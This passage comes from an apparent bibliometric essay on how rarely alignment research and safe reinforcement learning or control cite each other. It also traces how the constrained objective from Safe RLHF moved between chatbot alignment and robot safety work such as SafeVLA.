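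Only one of the seven, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, has a conference or journal in its entry. Five are arXiv preprints, and the entry for *Multi-principal assistance games* gives only a title and a year. A citation study restricted to published papers would therefore have found one crossing instead of seven. The restriction would matter less in the other direction, because 13 of the 17 works that *Concrete Problems* cites from safe reinforcement learning and control appeared in journals, books or proceedings. But *Concrete Problems* is itself a preprint, so a study that also excluded preprints as citing papers would have lost all 17.

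Gu and colleagues cite control about four times as often as alignment. In a single passage about an earlier survey, they cite 17 works on model predictive control (which plans a short way ahead and then replans), adaptive control, robust control and Lyapunov functions (used to prove stability). Other works recognisable by title as being about control methods, such as barrier functions and reachability, bring the total to at least 30, or 9% of the reference list.

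### Comparing the two directions

Put side by side, the two lists give the following counts:

| | Concrete Problems (2016) | Gu and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| References | 170 | 331 |
| Alignment | About 30 | 7 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 10 | The review's own subject |
| Control | 7 | At least 30 |
| Forum writing | 3 | 0 |
| Share crossing between alignment and the other side | 10% | 2.1% |

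Changing the rule does not close the gap between 10% and 2.1%. Leaving out the three works on robust decision-making, which come from operations research, would lower the alignment agenda's share to 8%, and including the five works on learning from people would raise it to 13%. For the safe reinforcement learning review, counting the two papers on assisting people as human-robot interaction would lower the share to 1.5%. Adding two borderline works, OpenAI's benchmark for safe exploration and a paper on safe reinforcement learning from human input, would raise it to 2.7%.

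It is less clear that the gap reflects a difference between the fields. *Concrete Problems* had to cite the literature on safe exploration because that is one of the five problems it sets out. Outside its section on safe exploration, it cites eight works from safe reinforcement learning and control, about 5% of its reference list. Gu and colleagues had no comparable need to cite alignment research. They also cite many works on applications such as traffic signals, video games and wireless networks, which reduces the share of every other subject in their list.

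The sizes of the literatures also matter, which is why the observed-to-expected ratio adjusts for them. If alignment made up 1% of everything that Gu and colleagues could reasonably have cited, chance would predict about three alignment references, and seven would be more than twice as many. If alignment made up 10%, chance would predict 33, and seven would be about a fifth of that. Nobody knows the true percentage, so alignment's 2.1% share of the references does not by itself show neglect.

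The two lists also differ in date as well as in the direction of citation. The alignment list dates from 2016, when there were few alignment papers to cite and authors had to draw on other fields. The safe reinforcement learning list is six years newer. With only one list from each side, we can't tell whether alignment authors cite other fields more than safe reinforcement learning authors do, or whether everyone did so more in 2016. García and Fernández's 2015 survey can't be used as an earlier comparison, because it predates all seven alignment works that the later review cites.

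The two lists also have works in common, which allows a small test of bibliographic coupling, the link between papers that share references. They share ten works, counting two editions of Sutton and Barto's textbook as one:

- Five are on safe reinforcement learning: García and Fernández's survey, two papers on safe exploration, one on robust decision-making and one on avoiding rare bad results.
- Four are general works on reinforcement learning, including the textbook and the papers on playing Atari games and Go.
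- The last is the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

Half of the safe reinforcement learning works in *Concrete Problems* therefore reappear in a specialist review six years later, which suggests that Amodei and colleagues knew the field's central papers. None of their seven control references reappears, even though the review cites at least 30 works on control. The two papers drew on different parts of a wide field. *Concrete Problems* cited work on reachability and aircraft verification, while Gu and colleagues drew mostly on control methods that engineers had already combined with learning.

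Co-citation would exaggerate the contact between the fields. It links every pair of works in a reference list, so the review's 7 alignment works and 30 control works produce 7 × 30 = 210 links between alignment and control. The list in *Concrete Problems* produces about the same number, from 30 alignment works and 7 control works. Each link has a strength of only 1, and most maps drop links that weak. But a map with a low threshold could show a dense connection between the fields based on only two surveys.

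### How two other surveys draw their borders

How survey authors divide up a subject also shows which communities they have in mind, although it can't replace a count of references. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), published in the *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems*, traces the growth of its subject to "both the control and reinforcement learning communities". Its background chapter presents the problem first from a control perspective and then from a reinforcement learning one. The survey arranges methods in the same order, from controllers that learn a better model of the machine, through reinforcement learning that encourages safety, to certificates for learned controllers. It also calls for realistic simulated tests so that the two communities can compare their methods fairly.

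The survey aims to join control to reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning researchers have read it. Gu and colleagues describe it as a study of safe reinforcement learning from the viewpoint of control and robotics, and their passage naming 17 control works summarizes it. This supports the view that control and machine learning were already growing closer around 2021. It is also a reason to expect that alignment research will reach control engineers, if at all, through reinforcement learning.

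*AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey of the field, is organised around four objectives: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. It separates forward alignment, which trains systems to be aligned, from backward alignment, which gathers evidence about how aligned they are and governs them accordingly. Forward alignment includes learning from feedback and coping with changed conditions. Coping with changed conditions was also one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, but safe exploration, another of the five, has no heading at this level. Work on constraints could still fit under robustness or controllability, so this structure doesn't show that the survey ignores safe reinforcement learning. It does suggest that the survey's authors, unlike Amodei and colleagues in 2016, did not see safe exploration as one of the main divisions of the subject.

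The fields also use "controllability" differently. In control theory it means that inputs can steer a system from any state to any other, while in an alignment survey it is more likely to mean that people can direct and correct an AI system.

These surveys may come from more closely connected research groups than their subjects suggest, a link that reference lists can't show. The safe reinforcement learning review has eight authors, two of whom were at Peking University. The contact address of *AI Alignment* begins with "pku.alignment", which suggests a group at the same university.

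### Citation flow between topics at ICLR

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tabulates citations between topics at the ICLR conference. The table has a row for safe reinforcement learning, so the study appears to come closer than any other published work to a direct count of citations between the fields, though it is not one. That count is still missing.

Huang instead asked whether reviewers recognise the papers that later change the direction of research, which he calls catalysts. He took all 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025, including rejected ones, and looked up their reference lists in Semantic Scholar. He kept only the references to other ICLR submissions.

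Huang turned each paper's title and abstract into a vector of 1,024 numbers, compressed the vectors to 50 dimensions, and used an algorithm to find dense groups of at least 50 papers. This produced 113 topics, which a language model named from their characteristic words and typical papers. One is "Safe RL", so safe reinforcement learning has a distinct enough vocabulary to form its own group at ICLR. CSET found no such cluster in its searches, probably because Huang's groups can be small, come from a single conference and depend on words alone.

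The "Safe RL" topic is small. Huang lists 59 papers for it, but in a table that seems to count only papers with a disruptiveness score. The same table includes 477 of the 798 papers on federated learning. At that rate, "Safe RL" would have about 100 papers, or 0.3% of the submissions. The topic also leaves out some work on robot safety. The 2023 paper *A Massively Parallel Benchmark for Safe Dexterous Manipulation* is grouped with a paper on fitting objects together, in a topic that appears to be about robotic manipulation.

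Alignment is harder to find, because none of the 27 topics named in the tables, out of 113, is alignment in the sense used here. The only label that contains the word, "Cross-ling. Align.", refers to matching texts across languages. An alignment topic may exist among the 86 unnamed ones, or the papers may be spread over the 55 topics that Huang assigns to language modelling, text embeddings and vision-language work. In either case, the two fields would fall under different topics, but this would show only that they use different vocabulary.

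The algorithm also assigned no topic to a third of the papers (12,102) because they lay outside any dense group. A paper that applies constrained reinforcement learning to a chatbot could easily lie between two groups and be left out of both. Papers that combine the fields are therefore among the most likely to be missing from a table of topics.

Huang counted the citations between topics, producing 15,556 records that each cover a pair of topics and a pair of years. The paper shows these counts only in a chart of the ten largest topics, such as diffusion-based image generation and adversarial robustness. "Safe RL" has far fewer papers than the smallest of these, which has 572, so it is not in the chart, and the paper gives no number for citations to or from it.

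If someone did extract that row, the counts would be small. Suppose the 100 papers on safe reinforcement learning each cited ten other ICLR papers, and an alignment topic made up 1% of the conference. If the papers cited without regard to topic, 10 of their 1,000 references would go to alignment. Finding only five would give a ratio of 0.5, which looks like clear separation, but a single survey with five more alignment references would raise it to 1.

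The restriction to ICLR papers is the more serious limit. Gu and colleagues list none of the seven alignment works they cite as ICLR papers, and neither *Concrete Problems* nor García and Fernández's survey was an ICLR paper. If the same review had been an ICLR submission, Huang's network would probably have recorded none of its seven citations to alignment work. It would also omit nearly all references to control research, which is published in other journals and conferences. Safe reinforcement learning and alignment could therefore have a good deal of contact through preprints even if there were few citations between them at ICLR.

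Huang also collected 792,018 later citations of 7,332 ICLR papers and recorded the field of each citing work. These data can't show how often robotics papers cite machine learning, because Semantic Scholar's field labels have no separate category for robotics. Robotics papers are counted with the rest of computer science.

For papers that Huang calls topic bridges, citations between their own topic and others rise from an average of 242 a year before publication to 849 a year afterwards, which might seem to show topics drawing together. Huang reports an 11.52-fold increase, which is the average of the individual papers' growth rates. The median is 4.36, and the ratio of 849 to 242 is 3.5.

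Much of that rise could come from ICLR's growth. For a 2021 paper, the comparison is between 2019–2020, when the conference averaged 2,081 submissions a year, and 2022–2024, when it averaged 5,259. So 2.5 times as many papers a year could cite earlier work, and each had more earlier ICLR papers to cite. According to the abstract, the increase is relative to matched controls from the same years, but Huang reports such controls only for papers that start new topics. An appendix also defines bridges as papers followed by a rise in citations between topics, which would make some of the growth automatic. The rise is therefore not good evidence that machine-learning topics in general are becoming better connected, and it has no bearing on safe reinforcement learning in particular.

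The only result specific to safe reinforcement learning concerns peer review. Huang scores each paper by how much the research that builds on it differs from the research it builds on, and compares its rank on this measure with its rank in reviewers' scores. Papers on safe reinforcement learning rank nine percentage points higher on this measure than in reviewers' scores, the third-largest gap in that direction of any topic. He suggests that reviewers undervalue niche areas. But when he generated the data in a different order, individual papers' ranks had almost no relation to their earlier ones, so an average over 59 papers is weak evidence that reviewers undervalue this topic.

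Coverage is also lower for recent submissions. Huang matched 98.8% of the 2017 submissions to a Semantic Scholar record, but only 70.9% of those from 2025, and the missing ones are mostly rejected papers that never appeared elsewhere. Most of ICLR's papers on language-model alignment probably date from recent years. A table of citation flows by year would therefore undercount alignment's references most in the years with the most alignment papers.

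## Methods and researchers that crossed after 2020

Nobody seems to have counted citations between safe reinforcement learning, robotics and alignment year by year, so evidence of change since 2020 has to come from individual methods and people. The best-documented case is Safe RLHF, a method for training chatbots, which researchers at Peking University published in October 2023. It trains a language model using the constrained Markov decision process, which safe reinforcement learning researchers often use for simulated robots.

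### The constraint in Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second model learns from their choices to score new answers. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. A single score has to cover everything people want, and their wishes can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer is more helpful but also more harmful than a refusal.

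In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank answers to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The annotators also labelled each answer safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories of harm. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model is meant to give harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.

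Ideally the cost of every possible answer would be at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so the team limited the average instead:

maximise J_R(θ) subject to J_C(θ) ≤ 0

θ stands for the language model's parameters, J_R(θ) is the expected reward, and J_C(θ) is the expected cost plus a margin d. The expected cost must therefore be at most −d, a bound that corresponds to the limit b on a delivery robot's collisions.

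The Lagrangian method turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight, λ:

minimise over θ, maximise over λ ≥ 0: −J_R(θ) + λ · J_C(θ)

Training alternates between updating the language model with the current λ and updating λ itself:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · J_C(θ)

The constant α scales each update to λ. In the second round of training, d was 3, λ started at 0.5 and α was 0.04. If the model's answers have an average cost of −1, they are harmless on average but above the required limit of −3. Then J_C = −1 + 3 = 2, and ln λ_new = −0.693 + 0.04 × 0.5 × 2 = −0.653, so λ rises to 0.52 and harm counts for slightly more in the next update. If the average cost were −5, J_C would be −2 and λ would fall to 0.48, so helpfulness would count for slightly more.

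A limit on the average cost can be met even when some answers are very bad. For example, nine answers with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of +10 average −3.5, which satisfies the limit. Moving the method from robots to language models also changes the problem. A robot can incur a cost at every step, such as for each collision, whereas Dai's team assign the whole cost at the end of the answer.

### Results of three rounds of training

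Dai's team trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, researchers tried to provoke harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the training set. On the team's test prompts, the share of answers that human annotators flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

The team also compared the models in pairs and converted the results to Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. In human judgements, the final model scored 364 points higher than Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer its answer about 89% and 80% of the time, respectively. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

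To test whether adjusting λ during training helped, the team also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. High and low weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights (1 and 2) still did worse than Safe RLHF according to GPT-4. Safe RLHF at least spares engineers a search for the right weight, but a fixed weight might still do as well, since the team tested none between 2 and 5.

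The results come from one small model and single-turn conversations. The test set included some prompts from the team's own attacks, so it probably resembled the training prompts. The team compared Safe RLHF only with other ways of using human feedback, not with other constrained algorithms. The experiment is good evidence that a constraint from safe reinforcement learning can work on a chatbot, but weaker evidence that Safe RLHF is the best way to apply one.

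### The debt to earlier work

Dai and colleagues list 56 references, and only two (3.6%) are on constrained reinforcement learning. One is Eitan Altman's textbook on constrained Markov decision processes. The other is a 2017 paper by Chow and colleagues on limiting risk, which Dai's team credits for the form of their objective. None of the references is on control theory, and most of the others concern language models and their harms.

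Safe RLHF draws on more earlier work than its reference list shows. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) identifies the algorithm in Safe RLHF as PPO-Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable penalty to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and cites Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) for it. Dai and colleagues do not cite the 2019 paper.

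That missing reference also complicates the idea of two separate fields, because the paper, like *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, is hard to assign to one of them. Ray, Achiam and Amodei worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei was the first author of *Concrete Problems*. The algorithm that Dai's team brought to alignment from safe reinforcement learning therefore came partly from an alignment researcher. Ray, Achiam and Amodei's paper also introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A successor to Safety Gym penalises robots for touching or moving vases, which resembles the example that *Concrete Problems* uses for negative side effects.

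### Five papers with three authors in common

The Peking group had worked on safe reinforcement learning before it published Safe RLHF. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced a library of constrained algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian, in May 2023. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym, tested 16 algorithms in 54 simulated environments and noted that safe reinforcement learning could also reduce toxicity in language models. The survey *AI Alignment* came out the same month as Safe RLHF. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later applied constraints to a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements.

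| Author | *OmniSafe* | *Safety-Gymnasium* | *Safe RLHF* | *AI Alignment* | *SafeVLA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiaming Ji | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Juntao (Josef) Dai | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yaodong Yang | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Borong Zhang | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Xuehai Pan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ruiyang Sun | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Jiayi Zhou | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

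Safe RLHF shares six of its eight authors with OmniSafe, which was written five months earlier, but the two papers have only three references in common: Altman's textbook, Chow and colleagues' paper, and the PPO paper. A database might match only two of these, because one list gives the textbook's 1999 edition and the other a 2021 edition. None of OmniSafe's 40 references is on alignment, unless one counts Ray, Achiam and Amodei, and Safe RLHF doesn't cite OmniSafe. The two papers therefore look distant by bibliographic coupling. Authors evidently choose references partly to suit their readers, so a citation map can show a gap between research areas even when the same people work in both.

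Co-authorship has the opposite weakness. The five papers have 33 authors. If OmniSafe, Safety-Gymnasium and SafeVLA count as safe reinforcement learning and the other two as alignment, eight of them have written in both fields. Every pair of papers shares at least three authors, so a network linking papers with a common author would have all ten possible links, six of them between the fields.

One busy laboratory could therefore change the result for a whole literature. In a hypothetical network with 5,000 links within the fields and 100 between them, 2% of links cross. Adding a laboratory head with 20 papers on each side would create 380 more links within the fields and 400 more between them. The share of crossing links would rise to 8.5% (500 of 5,880), even though every other researcher would be as separate from the other field as before.

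A network of authors could also hide the same laboratory's work across fields. If a study assigns each author to the field of most of their papers, as Roytburg and Miller may have done, then Ji, Dai and Yang count as safe reinforcement learning authors, with three papers in that field and two outside it. Their joint work on a chatbot would be recorded as collaboration within safe reinforcement learning.

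Software that matches authors by name can also split one researcher into two. OmniSafe lists "Juntao Dai" and Safe RLHF lists "Josef Dai", with the same e-mail address. The preprint of SafeVLA, by Zhang and colleagues, lists Josef, while the conference record lists Juntao. These papers would stay connected in the network because they share other authors, but if he were the only link between two groups, that link would disappear.

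### Two researchers from human-robot interaction

Anca Dragan has worked on both human-robot interaction and AI alignment. An older profile, Edge's *Anca Dragan*, lists her as an assistant professor at Berkeley whose laboratory develops algorithms for human-robot interaction, drawing on optimal control among other fields, and as one of the leaders of the Center for Human-Compatible AI. According to a newer profile, *Anca Dragan*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, she directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and remains at Berkeley as an associate professor.

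In a TechCrunch story copied on cur.at, she says the DeepMind group aims, among other things, to help models understand human preferences and work with people to learn their needs. Her Berkeley laboratory pursues much the same aims with robots. The systems she works on seem to have changed more than the subject of her research.

*Safe RLHF*, by Dai and colleagues, also cites one of her robotics papers, a 2017 paper by Sadigh, Dragan, Sastry and Seshia on learning reward functions from people's preferences. It cites the paper for the formula that turns the scores of two answers into the probability that a person prefers one of them, alongside *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which alignment researchers usually credit. Shankar Sastry also co-wrote one of the reachability papers that *Concrete Problems* cites.

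In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Anca Dragan*, Dragan doubts that current progress will lead to general AI soon, but worries that even narrow AI tools could have catastrophic side effects for society. It is unclear whether her papers would qualify for Riedel and Deibel's database, which included only work motivated by concern about transformative AI.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell's papers similarly move from a single machine that learns what one person wants to general questions about objectives. He wrote *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (2016) with Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, and later co-wrote *Multi-principal assistance games*, which deals with several people whose wishes differ. *AI Alignment* has a section on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It also cites a 2020 paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell for the point that a system trained on an incomplete objective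 may exploit what is missing.

Neither career is strong evidence of change after 2020. Dragan and Hadfield-Menell were writing about value alignment in 2016, when Dragan was already at the Center for Human-Compatible AI as an assistant professor. Her job later changed, and she now directs alignment research at one of the largest AI companies. That gives human-robot interaction more influence within alignment, but citation counts might not reflect it.

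### Constrained training of language models since 2023

Other researchers have taken up the constrained objective, mostly to fix weaknesses in Safe RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and requires the model to do so with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) traces this high-probability guarantee to a 2019 framework by Thomas and colleagues. It also describes another method that constrains the whole distribution of costs, since an average can hide one very harmful answer among nine harmless ones. Its own method leaves the model unchanged and weighs reward against cost as the model answers.

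*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes maximising reward while limiting cost as a popular formulation, and aims to avoid the memory needed to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a growing body of such work, and aims to prove that the final model solves the problem, rather than an average of the models produced during training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that handle images as well as text.

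These papers mainly discuss Safe RLHF and its successors. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) cites constrained reinforcement learning, but for the formulation it cites works by Altman and Chow, whom Dai's team also cited, and it gives the same 2021 date for Altman's textbook. The reference seems to have come through Safe RLHF, although the textbook is standard and could have been found independently.

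The clearest sign of a second transfer is *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Some training methods improve a model by trying slightly altered versions of it on people and comparing their reactions. An altered version could expose those people to harm even if the original was safe, which is the old problem of safe exploration. The paper cites *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* and Safe RLHF, along with work on safe exploration in constrained reinforcement learning that uses interior-point methods, which keep a search inside its limits throughout. It therefore takes an idea from safe reinforcement learning that Safe RLHF did not use. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, which applies reachability analysis to language models, is a comparable transfer from control theory.

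### Alignment ideas in robot safety

SafeVLA applies the constraint to robots again. Zhang and colleagues trained a robot model in simulated homes with five kinds of hazard, including fragile objects crowded together, a knife on the edge of a table and a hot stove. They set the cost limit at 20% of the cost of a baseline model that another method had trained for task success alone. Across three tasks (finding, picking up and fetching an object), total cost fell 83.58%, from 62.8 to 10.3, while the average success rate rose from 78% to 81%. When they trained the model in simpler rooms without the hazards, its cost on the object-finding task was nearly three times as high, so the method still depends on people to anticipate what could go wrong.

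SafeVLA, by Zhang and colleagues, cites both literatures. It cites Altman, OmniSafe and the review by Gu and colleagues for its framework, and *AI Alignment* for the need for alignment. It also discusses Safe RLHF as earlier work and mentions several studies on the safety of robots among people. But some of the SafeVLA team also wrote OmniSafe, Safe RLHF and *AI Alignment*, so several of the paper's most visible links between the fields are self-citations. SafeVLA also argues that safety methods for language models don't transfer directly to robots, because robots face physical hazards.

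Other robotics researchers have responded to SafeVLA with methods from control theory. *VLSA* (2025) objects that reinforcement learning usually treats safety as a soft objective, and instead enforces explicit constraints while the robot is acting, without further training. *ShieldVLA* (2026) uses reachability analysis to separate situations where the robot can safely pursue its task from those where it must recover first. It reports 57% lower safety cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 0.13 higher, averaged over five benchmarks. *SafeDojo* (2026) keeps the constrained Markov decision process but predicts collisions with a model that generates video of what would happen next, and includes a control-theoretic method among its baselines. Robotics researchers are engaging with a method that reached them through alignment research and testing it against their own standards.

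Some ideas have come from alignment more directly. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes AutoRT, a system whose prompts give robots a written "constitution" of rules. The name recalls Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training language models with written principles. ShieldVLA uses an AI model to score what the robot sees against written criteria, so people don't need to label unsafe situations by hand. Alignment researchers often use AI feedback in much the same way.

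"Alignment" has also become a common word in this literature. SafeVLA and ShieldVLA both call their training "safety alignment", meaning training a robot to respect physical limits. The shared word does not by itself show contact with research on chatbots.

### A narrowing gap or a few carriers

The gap may be narrowing, because constrained training has spread beyond the group that first applied it to chatbots. Ideas have also moved in both directions, and language model researchers have since adopted reachability and safe exploration as well as the original constraint. Nothing comparable stands out in the earlier reference lists, where Gu and colleagues mostly cited alignment research to support definitions.

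But three people wrote all five of the Peking papers, and many later papers build on Safe RLHF or SafeVLA. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, still finds the literature divided between robot learning, adversarial machine learning, alignment and the safety of autonomous systems, with "limited cross-pollination". Surveys that claim to be the first to bring a subject together have a reason to emphasise such divisions, but this one covers the area where contact should be easiest, because a robot controlled by a language model concerns all four communities.

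The connection between control and reinforcement learning looks more deliberate. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym*, a set of tests that lets researchers from both communities compare their methods on the same robots, partly to bring the communities closer together. Safety-Gymnasium cites their paper. Crossings into alignment have relied more on individual researchers who already knew both subjects.

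The number of papers also favours the second reading. The 12 papers discussed here follow Safe RLHF or SafeVLA, counting SafeVLA itself. A full search would find more, but ICLR alone averaged more than 5,000 submissions a year from 2022 to 2024. A search for crossings also can't show how many papers ignore the other field. The examples suggest that one family of methods has crossed successfully, while contact between the wider literatures may have changed little.

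Citation counts may miss even that success. The first alignment paper to use a constraint had to cite a textbook from outside the field, but later papers can cite Safe RLHF. Most classifications would count Safe RLHF as alignment, and so would record those references as alignment citing itself. A falling share of citations from alignment to safe reinforcement learning could therefore mean that alignment researchers had lost interest in the method, or that they had adopted it so fully that they no longer needed to cite its source.
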